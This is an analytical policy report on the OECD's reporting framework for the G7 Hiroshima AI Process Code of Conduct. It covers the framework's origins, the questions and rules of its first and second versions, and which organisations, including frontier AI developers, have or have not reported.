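# The OECD reporting framework for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct

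## How the G7 code of conduct came to have a reporting framework

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), an initiative on advanced AI, in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. Its main product is a voluntary Code of Conduct of 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy forum in Paris, has run a reporting framework for the Code, which consists of a questionnaire and the rules around it. Organisations use the questionnaire to describe publicly how they apply the 11 actions.

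A handful of companies, most of them American, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. These companies, which include OpenAI, are called frontier developers. Most governments, including Japan's and Canada's, have no frontier developer in their own country and learn about the models largely from what the companies choose to disclose.

Those disclosures contain two kinds of information. Capability information covers what a developer's models can do now or may soon do, such as a test result showing that a model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in software. Practice information covers how a developer finds, limits and oversees risks, such as who has to approve a release. Frontier developers already publish a good deal of both. A system card is released with a model and describes its tests, limits and safeguards. A frontier safety framework is a standing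 policy that states which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes its system cards on a public website and calls its frontier safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2026 action plan of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), the wider group of governments that support the process, Anthropic says it also reports on how it carries out that policy through the OECD's framework. Governments can therefore get the same material in more than one way, so the value of the OECD's framework depends on what it adds.

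### From the Hiroshima summit to the Code

*Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025), written by two Japanese officials closely involved in the process, begins its account of the origins with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. When the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima on 19–21 May 2023, they told their ministers to set up a process on generative AI with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental body, and to hold discussions by the end of the year. The leaders suggested governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics, but not dangerous capabilities.

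On 30 October 2023, two days before Britain's AI Safety Summit, the G7 leaders welcomed two documents in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023): a set of 11 Guiding Principles, and the Code of Conduct, which turns the same 11 points into actions and adds detail. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists risks that developers should test for, starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, followed by offensive cyber capabilities. Further down, it lists models that copy themselves or train other models, along with bias, disinformation and threats to privacy.

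On 1 December the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) put both documents into a Comprehensive Policy Framework, together with an OECD report on generative AI and some joint projects. They also extended the principles to everyone who builds, supplies or uses AI, and added a twelfth principle on digital literacy and responsible use. This wider scope is probably one reason the reporting framework later attracted deployers, organisations that put an AI system to use without having trained the underlying model.

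The 11 actions fall into four rough groups:

| Group | Actions in the Code |
|---|---|
| Finding and reducing risk | 1: identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across a system's life, including before release. 2: find and fix vulnerabilities and misuse after release. 6: invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders. |
| Disclosure | 3: report publicly on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. 4: share information and report incidents. 5: adopt and disclose governance and risk management policies. |
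| Research and public benefit | 8: prioritise research on safety and societal risks. 9: develop AI for problems such as climate, health and education. |
| Content, standards and data | 7: help users identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks. 10: advance international technical standards. 11: protect personal data and intellectual property. |

The disclosure actions cover both capability and practice information. Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with details of their safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A thorough system card would supply most of that. Action 4 goes further and includes sharing evaluation reports and findings of dangerous capabilities with other developers and, "as appropriate", with public authorities. Action 5 covers practice information,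 and a published frontier safety framework meets much of it.

A developer can do all of this without involving the OECD. A questionnaire about how organisations apply the Code is therefore separate from the disclosures that the Code calls for. For example, a company can truthfully answer that it publishes its safety test results, and link to them, without including any of them in the answer.

### Why Japan wanted a voluntary instrument

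The Code is not binding. The G7 presented it as guidance for organisations to follow while governments worked out more lasting rules, and let each jurisdiction apply it in its own way, both of which suited Japan.

Japan had been promoting shared AI principles since its previous G7 presidency in 2016. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, recounts that Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister and now prime minister, proposed eight principles for AI research and development. These shaped the principles that the OECD adopted in 2019. At home, Japan has relied mainly on "soft law", meaning guidelines without penalties. Yoshinaga attributes this to a hope that AI will relieve labour shortages in an ageing society, a concern that legislation moves too slowly for the technology, and a fear that detailed rules would stifle innovation. Yoshinaga also thinks binding global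 rules are unlikely, because countries differ too much in legal tradition and capacity, and describes Japan's aim as gradual convergence through shared principles.

Japan also had a strategic reason. According to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Japan recognises that it cannot set standards by dominating the industry, as the United States can, or drive global standardisation as the European Union does. It has instead promoted interoperability, meaning that different countries base their rules on agreed principles. As the only Asian member of the G7, and one on fairly neutral terms with the others, it is well placed to broker this. CSIS concludes that interoperability matters more in Japan's strategy than reducing AI risks at home. If so, getting better information about frontier models was at most a secondary aim for Japan, the process's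 main sponsor.

The voluntary method also depends on conditions that may not exist in other countries. Yoshinaga explains that Japanese companies tend to follow government guidelines even when the law doesn't require it, because ignoring them can damage a company's reputation, lose it official support, or bring stricter law later. Yoshinaga believes that foreign firms in Japan face some of this pressure too. It seems unlikely to affect a frontier developer in California as much as it affects NTT, Japan's large telecommunications group.

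### From a promise of monitoring to a questionnaire

In the Code, the G7 undertook to develop proposals for monitoring tools that would help organisations "stay accountable" for carrying out the actions. G7 ministers acted on this commitment in Trento on 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency. *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, an annex to their declaration, gives two purposes for monitoring: to foster accountability in the development of advanced AI, and to understand the impact and effectiveness of the Code. Telling governments what the models can do is not a stated purpose, though a government could reasonably hope to learn some of this from the monitoring. The G7 asked the OECD to design the mechanism, and the leaders repeated their commitment at their June summit in Apulia.

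A task force advised on the draft. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 members, and most of them are companies:

- the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI;
- the cloud, data and software firms Amazon Web Services, Databricks and OpenText;
- NEC and NTT from Japan, and iGenius and Leonardo from Italy;
- two research bodies, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and France's national metrology laboratory;
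- SaferAI, a European nonprofit that works on AI risk management.

Companies, governments and academics all contributed to the questionnaire, including many of the organisations that would later have to answer it. Being involved probably made those organisations more willing to take part. It may also have made probing questions less likely, although the published documents do not record who argued for what.

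The OECD's staff, its Secretariat, then piloted the draft from 19 July to 6 September 2024, and 20 organisations from 10 countries responded. (*Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the Italian G7 presidency's summary, gives the start date as 9 July.) Five of the countries belong to the G7: the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and Canada. The other five were Israel, Switzerland, Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands. No organisation from France or Italy, the two remaining G7 countries, took part, though both countries had members on the task force. Participants included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems.

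The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) summarises the feedback that organisations gave on the draft. They praised its coverage and its close fit with the Code. Most of their requests were about making it easier to fill in: 14 organisations wanted repetitive questions merged, 13 wanted freer formatting, such as bullet points and hyperlinks, and 12 wanted clearer instructions, including word limits and examples. Nine asked for explanations of key terms, and one of the terms they found ambiguous was "advanced AI systems", the systems the Code covers. Six wanted a better match with other voluntary schemes, such as the commitments that companies had made to the White House, so that they could use one set of answers for several purposes. The summary mentions no request for more demanding questions, which is unsurprising because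 the organisations giving feedback were the ones that would have to answer them.

Another six participants wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of these worried about exposing confidential or commercially sensitive material. This was not a problem during the pilot, because the G7 members had decided to keep all submissions confidential to encourage candour. For the actual framework, the OECD instead expected organisations to publish their answers and told them to leave out anything confidential or sensitive. This choice did much to determine what governments could learn from the framework. Anyone can read a public report, including a government with no other access to the company. But a developer has good reason to keep the details of a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard out of a public document, and the framework had no confidential channel for reporting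 them.

The G7 digital ministers (2024) discussed the findings at Cernobbio on 15 October and set a target of the end of the year. They also planned a brand that participating organisations could use to identify themselves, which would benefit the companies more than readers of the reports. Teramura and Iida write that the G7 agreed on the final questionnaire and operating details in December.

### The launch and Japan's investment since

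The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025, in the same month as the AI Action Summit in Paris. It promised that companies would "for the first time" provide comparable information on how they manage AI risks, and it named 13 companies that had pledged to report. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). Meta and Mistral AI had helped with the draft but were not on the list. The large Japanese share fits Yoshinaga's account of how Japanese companies respond to official encouragement.

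Japan has kept working on the project since its presidency ended. In May 2024 its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the HAIP Friends Group at an OECD meeting in Paris. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined online and said that the principles and the Code would play a crucial role, according to *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In February 2025 the group added a Partners' Community for companies and international organisations. Part of its stated purpose, according to Teramura and Iida, is to get AI developers in each country to participate in the reporting framework. Japan has also hosted two meetings of the group in Tokyo. The second, in March 2026, drew 190 participants, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026).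 At that meeting the OECD announced a pilot of the revised questionnaire that it launched in May as version 2.0.

The effort involves little money. *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, a summary of AI budget requests for fiscal 2026 from Japan's Cabinet Office, lists about 300 million yen for international coordination on AI out of roughly 189 billion, less than 0.2 percent, and the Friends Group's meetings are only part of that. Japan has mostly contributed diplomatic attention, and it expects commercial benefits as well as a safer technology. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, places the process within a policy that also aims to expand Japan's AI business abroad. In a message to the second Tokyo meeting, Takaichi (2026), in *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, called AI a cornerstone of national growth strategy before discussing the risks.

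On the most hopeful view, the reports inform governments, because an official in Tokyo or Ottawa can read in one place, under common headings, how developers handle risk. A more sceptical view is that they restate public material. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) reports that some participants said they had answered mainly by reorganising what was already public. The reports may also chiefly serve the companies that write them and the search for common international standards, with anything governments learn being a by-product.

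## What the questionnaire asks and the rules for submitting a report

How much a government can learn from a report depends on what the OECD asks and what it lets organisations leave out. The first version of the questionnaire, which the OECD used until May 2026, has 39 questions in seven sections. Each section of the blank form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, lists the actions of the Code that it covers, and together the sections cover all 11.

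| Section | What it asks about | Questions | Opening with "does", "is" or "are" | Code actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | How the organisation defines risks, tests for them and hears about them from outsiders | 8 | 4 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | Responses to known risks, data quality, copyright, privacy, cybersecurity | 8 | 0 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
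| 3. Transparency reporting | Public documentation, sharing of evaluation results, privacy policies, sources of training data | 5 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Governance and incident management | The place of AI risk in the organisation's governance, staff training, incident records | 8 | 5 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, labels and watermarks | 2 | 1 | 7, 10 |
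| 6. Research and investment | Work on safety, content provenance, and social and environmental risks | 4 | 1 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Human and global interests | Public benefits, digital literacy, the UN Sustainable Development Goals | 4 | 3 | 9 |

On the blank form, 38 of the 39 questions have an empty box for a free-text answer, and the one on incident reports has "[Yes/No]". Eighteen questions begin with "does", "is" or "are". Most of these also ask for details or examples, but seven don't, including the ones on privacy policies and sources of training data, so an organisation could answer those seven in a word.

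The OECD set no page limit, and the first 24 reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a review by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The reviewers think the questionnaire's "Does your organization do X?" phrasing partly explains why so many answers stayed general. For example, companies tended to confirm that they had privacy practices without describing them in any detail.

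Six questions bear most directly on capability and practice information:

- **Risk thresholds (1a).** How does the organisation define or classify different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks"?
- **Red-teaming (1c).** How does it test, for example by red-teaming, whether a model or system is fit to move beyond the development stage?
- **Incident reports (1d).** Does it use incident reports, including those that other organisations share, to help identify risks?
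- **Security (2g).** How does it protect its most valuable secrets, for example by limiting access to unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model?
- **Public documentation (3a).** Does it publish clear reports on the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of its systems? How often does it update them, how do they reflect major releases, and do they include the results of evaluations and red-teaming?
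- **Sharing results (3b).** How does it share the outcome of risk evaluations with others, including governments?

None of the 39 questions asks what a model can do. Question 3a comes closest, but it is about what the organisation's other documents contain. The form also covers the organisation as a whole, so a developer with a dozen models can describe its general approach without naming any of them. In effect, the first version collects information about practices, and a government that wants to know about capabilities has to follow the links.

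### From the form to publication

An organisation can report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. This rule excludes organisations from 13 countries in the Friends Group, according to Bogen and colleagues.

Someone at the organisation first opens an account with their name, work email address and job title, which the OECD uses to authenticate the answers. Colleagues can share the questions in a Word document, but the OECD accepts only the online form. The OECD estimated that the first version would take three to four hours, depending on how much information was available and how much internal coordination it needed. That is enough time to summarise existing documents but probably not to write new ones, so the OECD seems to have expected organisations to work from material they already had.

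The organisation must answer every question, but "not applicable" appears to count as an answer. Bogen and colleagues found several reports that used it repeatedly. TELUS Digital, part of the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS, marked multiple sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

The organisation must also attest that the report is accurate and true, to the best of its knowledge, at the time of submission. A company that weakens a safeguard a month later therefore hasn't made a false statement. Later changes should appear in updates. Organisations must complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months, and the OECD can request "complementary submissions" in between.

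The Secretariat's checks are few. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which repeats the first version's rules, lists three things that the Secretariat will verify:

- The organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It has answered all the questions.
- Its supporting materials, such as links, are accessible.

According to the same page, the Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Its staff therefore have no duty to notice if a company's safety policy contradicts the company's answer, though they should notice if the link to the policy is broken.

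The OECD then publishes the full report on its AI policy website under the organisation's name. It also lists the organisation under the HAIP Brand, the recognition scheme the G7 planned in 2024. The OECD's *HAIP Brand* page describes a logo with a cherry blossom for Japan's presidency and an olive tree for Italy's. The OECD says that listing an organisation does not endorse its practices or certify that it complies with the Code.

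A newer disclaimer, above the current list of reports, adds that the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the content of submissions before publication. This is consistent with the three checks only if those checks don't count as reviewing content. Either way, the submitting organisation is solely responsible for accuracy.

### Confidential material

For the first version, the OECD told organisations that they "should not" include confidential or proprietary data. Under the current, stricter disclaimer, organisations "must not" include confidential, proprietary, personal "or otherwise sensitive" information, and they accept responsibility for anything they disclose, even by accident.

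For example, if a developer finds that an unreleased model gives real help with designing a pathogen, that finding does not belong in the report, even if the developer might be willing to share it with a friendly government.

One possible way round this is the rule that the OECD "may request additional non-public supporting information" from an organisation. But only the OECD can start the exchange, and the rules don't specify what would prompt a request, what the OECD could do with the material or whether member governments could see it. Since the Secretariat doesn't assess substance, it would probably use such requests mostly for routine checks, such as confirming where an organisation is based.

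There is no public sign that the OECD has ever used this power. Its posts about the 2026 reports mention no such request, and neither do Bogen and colleagues, who interviewed people involved in designing the framework. This is weak evidence, because a private request would leave no public trace.

### Grounds for delisting

The OECD may remove an organisation from the HAIP Brand page on any of four grounds:

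- The organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It has not completed the questionnaire in over a year.
- It fails to respond in time to a request for a complementary submission.
- It acted in a way that is "not in line with its submission", or it gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

The last of these is the most powerful on paper, because it would let the OECD hold a company to its own description of its practices, which is more than the Code does. But someone would first have to discover that the practices do not match the description, and the Secretariat does not look for mismatches. The published rules also include no complaints procedure, so it is unclear what a journalist or former employee with evidence should do with it.

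The one-year limit is much easier to apply, and the OECD has so far been lenient about it. Nineteen of the 25 reports from 2025 appeared by the end of April that year, so they were more than a year old on 1 May 2026. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations that want to report, still counts all 25 as participants on that date. Insisting on new answers to the old questionnaire would have made little sense that spring, because the OECD had announced in March that it was streamlining it.

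That reason no longer applies. By early December 2026, 16 of the 25 organisations had reported again. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had published nothing for more than a year, though TELUS's new report may cover TELUS Digital. Their old reports remain on the OECD's public list. The brand page is separate from that list, so the OECD could have removed a logo and kept the report, but it has not announced any delisting.

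The OECD reposted the formal rules for the version 2.0 pilot with the same duties, checks and grounds for delisting. Apart from tougher language on confidentiality, the main change is in tone. When it launched the new version, the OECD (2026) wrote that organisations "are invited to update their reports annually". "Invited" describes how the OECD has treated late reports more accurately than the earlier wording did.

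### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted to make the form easier to complete so that more organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones, would take part. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the same seven sections and reduces the number of questions from 39 to 31, but it also has 43 lettered follow-ups. The new form is probably quicker to fill in mainly because so much of it consists of tick-boxes.

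Many questions now start with a list of practices to tick and then ask for a description. Question 2, on how organisations find risks, lists 17 practices, from internal red-teaming to tests in under-represented languages. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that readers can now see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. Bogen and colleagues had recommended this mix in January 2026. They also suggested adding quantitative measurements and showing which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked. Version 2.0 has no field for audits of the report itself, and the only figures it requests directly, the organisation's size and the staff time and money it spends on compliance, are optional.

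Some boxes describe legal positions more than practices. Under copyright, a company can tick that its training "comprises a non-consumptive use" of the underlying data, or that it processes data as part of "transformative" preparation. These terms resemble the arguments AI companies make against copyright claims, and readers learn little from a tick about what the company does with the data.

Organisations now state whether they are model developers (which train models), application developers (which build products on them) or deployers, and they can choose more than one role. Icons beside each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for. The icons direct deployers to 22 of the 31 questions, and model developers and application developers to 30 each. The question about sources of training data is recommended only for model developers, who are also the only group not directed to the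 one about telling users that they are interacting with AI. The questions not recommended for deployers include those on secure testing and bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report flaws. The icons are only recommendations, and most questions have an asterisk that makes an answer compulsory, although many of these offer "Not applicable" as an option.

**AI agents** are systems that use tools and act with some autonomy to reach a goal. The first version of the questionnaire does not mention them. Question 14 of version 2.0 asks whether the organisation develops or deploys them. If so, the organisation ticks the controls it applies: limits on what the agent can do, human oversight or a means of interrupting the agent, monitoring, and logs of its actions. It can also tick "Not currently implemented". Other questions include boxes on risks from several agents interacting and on telling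 users when a system is acting on their behalf.

In the first results, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September build or deploy agents, and 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems the agent can reach as well as the model. A count of organisations with some relevant practice would have made the group look more thorough than its free-text answers do.

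Most questions now have a field headed "Tools used / Metrics used", where organisations can name entries in the OECD's online Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI or propose new ones. This should help small companies find out what others use. The field is for the names of metrics, not scores, so a developer can name the test it uses to measure its model's cyberattack skills without reporting the result.

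The OECD also drew on other voluntary schemes, as some participants in the 2024 pilot had wanted. A note on risk thresholds refers to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. Two items come from commitments made in New Delhi, including a new question about whether organisations publish statistics on how people use their AI. The questionnaire also overlaps considerably with European law. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that CeSIA found 80 percent of the questions refer to requirements that the EU regime covers, and that 58 percent of these, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partially. A company that has prepared evidence to comply with the EU rules can therefore reuse a good part of it.

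### Old and new wording compared

The question on incident reports improved the most. In the first version, an organisation could answer just "yes" when asked whether it used such reports to help identify risks. Question 2B now asks how it uses them after deployment "to identify emerging issues, update risks assessments, and trigger corrective action". The question is compulsory and has no tick-boxes, so an organisation has to describe some process or leave an obvious gap.

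The new question also handles risk thresholds better. The old one mentioned unreasonable risks only as an example of a category. The new one has a box for organisations that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as those related to chemical or biological weapons, and require safeguards once a model reaches them. A compulsory follow-up, 1A, asks how the organisation decides when a severe risk would be "unreasonable" unless adequately mitigated. An organisation without formal thresholds can describe its policies or decision process instead. This is reasonable for deployers, but it also lets frontier developers avoid committing themselves.

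Organisations now tick internal and third-party red-teaming separately, and state whether any national AI safety or security institute took part in testing. This would interest a government whose own institute was not involved, although organisations aren't asked which institute it was. Question 2A now asks for a description of who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place first. This may be the most useful addition in version 2.0 for learning about organisations' practices.

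The question on public documentation got slightly weaker. The first version asked whether an organisation's documents included "details and results" of its safety evaluations, while the equivalent box in version 2.0 refers to a "summary of results". The old question about how documents reflect significant new releases has become a box for updates "at or before major product releases". However, the new form also asks for links to the public information, which will make it easier for readers to find.

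Version 2.0 no longer mentions "harmful bias", "disinformation" or the UN Sustainable Development Goals, all of which were in the first version. The nearest equivalents are "fairness", "information integrity" and "societal or public benefits". The OECD's list of key updates does not mention this change. The new terms are broader, so an organisation that has never tested for bias, for example, can now more easily give a complete answer.

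Version 2.0 has no compulsory question directly about capabilities. The closest is an optional prompt under 1A for examples of contexts in which an organisation's models or systems "could, in your assessment, pose unreasonable or intolerable risk". A candid answer from a frontier developer would give governments some information about what its models can do, within the limits of the ban on sensitive content, but a developer can skip the prompt and still file a complete report.

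## Who has reported and who has not

The OECD had published 60 reports by 30 November 2026. It published 25 in 2025, 31 on 2 October 2026 and four in November 2026. The reports came from 44 organisations in 11 countries. Only five of the 44 are frontier developers, even under a broad definition that includes Amazon and Microsoft.

| | 2025 | 2 October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All reports** | 25 | 31 | 4 |
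| Japan | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| United States | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other countries | 4 (Denmark, India, Israel, Romania) | 3 (India, Luxembourg, Romania) | 0 |
| **Large organisations (250 or more employees)** | 19 | at least 16 | not known |
| **Frontier developers** | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The 2025 figure for large organisations comes from the appendix to the review by Bogen and colleagues, plus Infosys, a large Indian IT company that reported after they had finished counting. Of the other six organisations that year, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than 10 employees. The OECD's list doesn't give sizes, so the figure for October 2026 is a minimum. It covers 13 large companies that had also reported in 2025 and three newcomers that are clearly large: the software company OpenText, the advertising company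 Criteo, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro.

France accounts for most of the growth. It held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in Paris, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. Nine of the 15 newcomers in October were French. Japan, which started the process, had supplied the most reports in 2025. Participation therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether a government at home is promoting the framework. Two G7 members, Britain and Italy, have had no reporter in either round. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company reports from the United States.)

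Many kinds of organization have reported. Of the first 24, in 2025, eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, according to Bogen and colleagues. The other 10 combined the two roles or took another approach. The public list for 2026 doesn't show roles, but few of the newcomers are known for training large models. Cohere, a Canadian company, is the main exception. Other newcomers include Jus Mundi, which makes a legal research tool, Malt, a marketplace for freelancers, and Ubie, a Japanese health company. Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, has reported twice.

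The OECD wanted this variety from version 2.0, and a hospital or transport operator may learn more from RATP's report than from OpenAI's. But the variety makes the total number of reports a poor measure of what governments can learn about frontier models. Frontier developers submitted one in five reports in 2025 and about one in nine in 2026.

### Why the totals for 2025 differ

Published accounts of the first round give its size as 19, 20, 24 or 25 reports. The dates on the OECD's list explain all four numbers:

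- **19** is the first batch, which the OECD announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The announcement has 20 entries because it names Rakuten twice.
- **20** adds TELUS Digital, whose report appeared on 28 May. This is the number of organisations covered in the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the analysis of the first round that came out in September 2025.
- **24** adds Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA, which all appeared in October and November. Bogen and colleagues reviewed this set.
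- **25** adds Infosys, on 29 December.

The OECD's September analysis could not have covered all 25 reports, because five had not yet been published. One of the five was Amazon's, so the OECD's main findings from the first round leave out a frontier developer. The OECD has since described the analysis as covering 25 reports, both on its web page *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* and in a blog post from November 2026.

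### Pledges and submissions

All 13 companies that pledged in February 2025 to take part have reported. The deadline for the first round was 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The OECD had published 12 of the 13 reports by 23 April, and Amazon's followed on 31 October.

The pledges for version 2.0 have been much less reliable so far. When the OECD launched it in May 2026, 56 organisations had pledged to report, but only 21 of them had a report on the public list six months later. Those without a report include Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, Capgemini and Zalando, along with many small French companies. Of the 35 reports published in 2026, 14 came from organisations that were not on the pledge list, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT.

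Some of the missing reports may still arrive. The OECD encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September, but it accepts reports at any time and will use those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analytical report. Still, a pledge requires almost nothing of a company and puts its name in a launch announcement, so it would be a mistake to count the 56 as participants.

### The frontier developers

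| Company | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported | Did not appear on the May 2026 pledge list |
| Google | Reported | Reported | See below |
| Microsoft | Reported | Reported | Pledged in both rounds |
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported | Pledged in both rounds |
| Amazon | Reported | No report | Pledged in both rounds |
| Mistral AI | No report | No report | Eligible; pledged in May 2026 |
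| Meta | No report | No report | Eligible; has not pledged |
| xAI | No report | No report | Eligible; has not pledged |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers | No report | No report | Not eligible |

Google probably reported again in 2026. In text copies of the OECD's list, its 2025 entry has no name, and neither does an American entry dated 2 October 2026. The counts here treat the 2026 entry as Google's.

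Amazon may be late again, as it was in the first round. Until it reports, readers have only its answers to the old questionnaire, which had no questions about AI agents.

Mistral AI's absence is more surprising. It is France's best-known model developer, it sat on the task force that advised on the first questionnaire, and it made its pledge at a launch in its home city. Meta also sat on the task force. Bogen and colleagues noted in January 2026 that fewer than half of the task force's 17 members had reported. OpenText has since reported, but Databricks and the two Italian companies, iGenius and Leonardo, have not.

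Meta, xAI and Mistral AI do not appear to have publicly explained why they have not reported. Bogen and colleagues asked more generally what deters organisations from reporting. Some people said it takes time to decide what to include and how to present it, and some specialised companies thought the framework was meant for developers of large general-purpose models. Neither explanation fits Meta, which has enough staff to complete the questionnaire and helped to shape it.

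A more likely reason is that companies lose little by not reporting. Bogen and colleagues point out that outsiders find it hard to tell from the reports which companies have better practices, so a company with good practices gains little reputation by reporting. They suggest that governments could consider good reports when they buy AI systems or choose partners. A government without a frontier developer has some influence as a customer. It could ask Meta or xAI for a report before signing a contract, since the rules don't prevent either company from submitting one.

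### Organisations that the rules exclude

Chinese developers are not eligible to report, because China meets none of the conditions in the OECD's eligibility rule. DeepSeek's absence therefore does not show whether it would be willing to report.

The same rule shuts out organisations from some of the countries that support the process. The HAIP Friends Group had grown to 57 countries and one region by October 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). Bogen and colleagues found in January 2026 that organisations from 13 of them could not report:

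- **Southeast Asia:** Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam;
- **Africa and the Gulf:** Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates;
- **the European Union:** Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus.

The three European cases are uncertain. The EU itself adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which is one way to qualify, but it is unclear whether this covers companies in its member states. Indonesia and Thailand are in the process of joining the OECD, which would make their organisations eligible.

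The rule seems to still apply in version 2.0. The OECD kept it in the rules for the pilot of the new version, and the launch announcement mentioned no change for excluded countries. None of the 35 reports published in 2026 comes from any of the 13.

Ministers from Malaysia and Cambodia gave the keynote speeches at the Friends Group's March 2026 meeting in Tokyo, and one aim of the discussions there was to bring in more countries from the Global South, according to the Japanese ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*. Yet companies in Malaysia and Cambodia cannot file a report. Bogen and colleagues recommend opening the framework to the whole group, and name Indonesia, the Emirates, Thailand and Nigeria as places with significant AI development.

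Excluded governments lose little in practice. The rule restricts who can report, but anyone can read the results, so an official in Nairobi has the same access to Anthropic's answers as one in Ottawa. Excluded governments can't get their own companies' practices onto the public list, but most eligible governments haven't done so either. Even if every country with a reporting organization belongs to the Friends Group, at least 33 of the group's 44 eligible countries have none.

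### How much of the frontier the reports cover

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three companies that make the strongest models available to the public, have each reported twice. Readers can therefore compare each company's answers across two years.

Reporting is less complete among the seven American companies that could reasonably count as frontier developers: these three plus Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Five of the seven reported in 2025 and four in 2026.

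Coverage could also be measured against the number of companies that have published a frontier safety framework, since these companies have accepted that their models might become dangerous enough to need one. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) put that number at 12 or more. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all have such a framework and reported in 2026, which gives coverage of roughly two-fifths. Including Amazon, which reported in 2025, raises it to about half.

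The most important reporting gap for a government without a frontier developer is probably in models that anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral AI all release such models, and none of them has reported so far. When a Japanese or Canadian company runs one of these models on its own computers, the developer cannot monitor how people use it or switch it off. The company and its government must then manage more of the risk themselves, so they have a greater need to know how the developer tested the model.

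## The view that the reports give governments usable information

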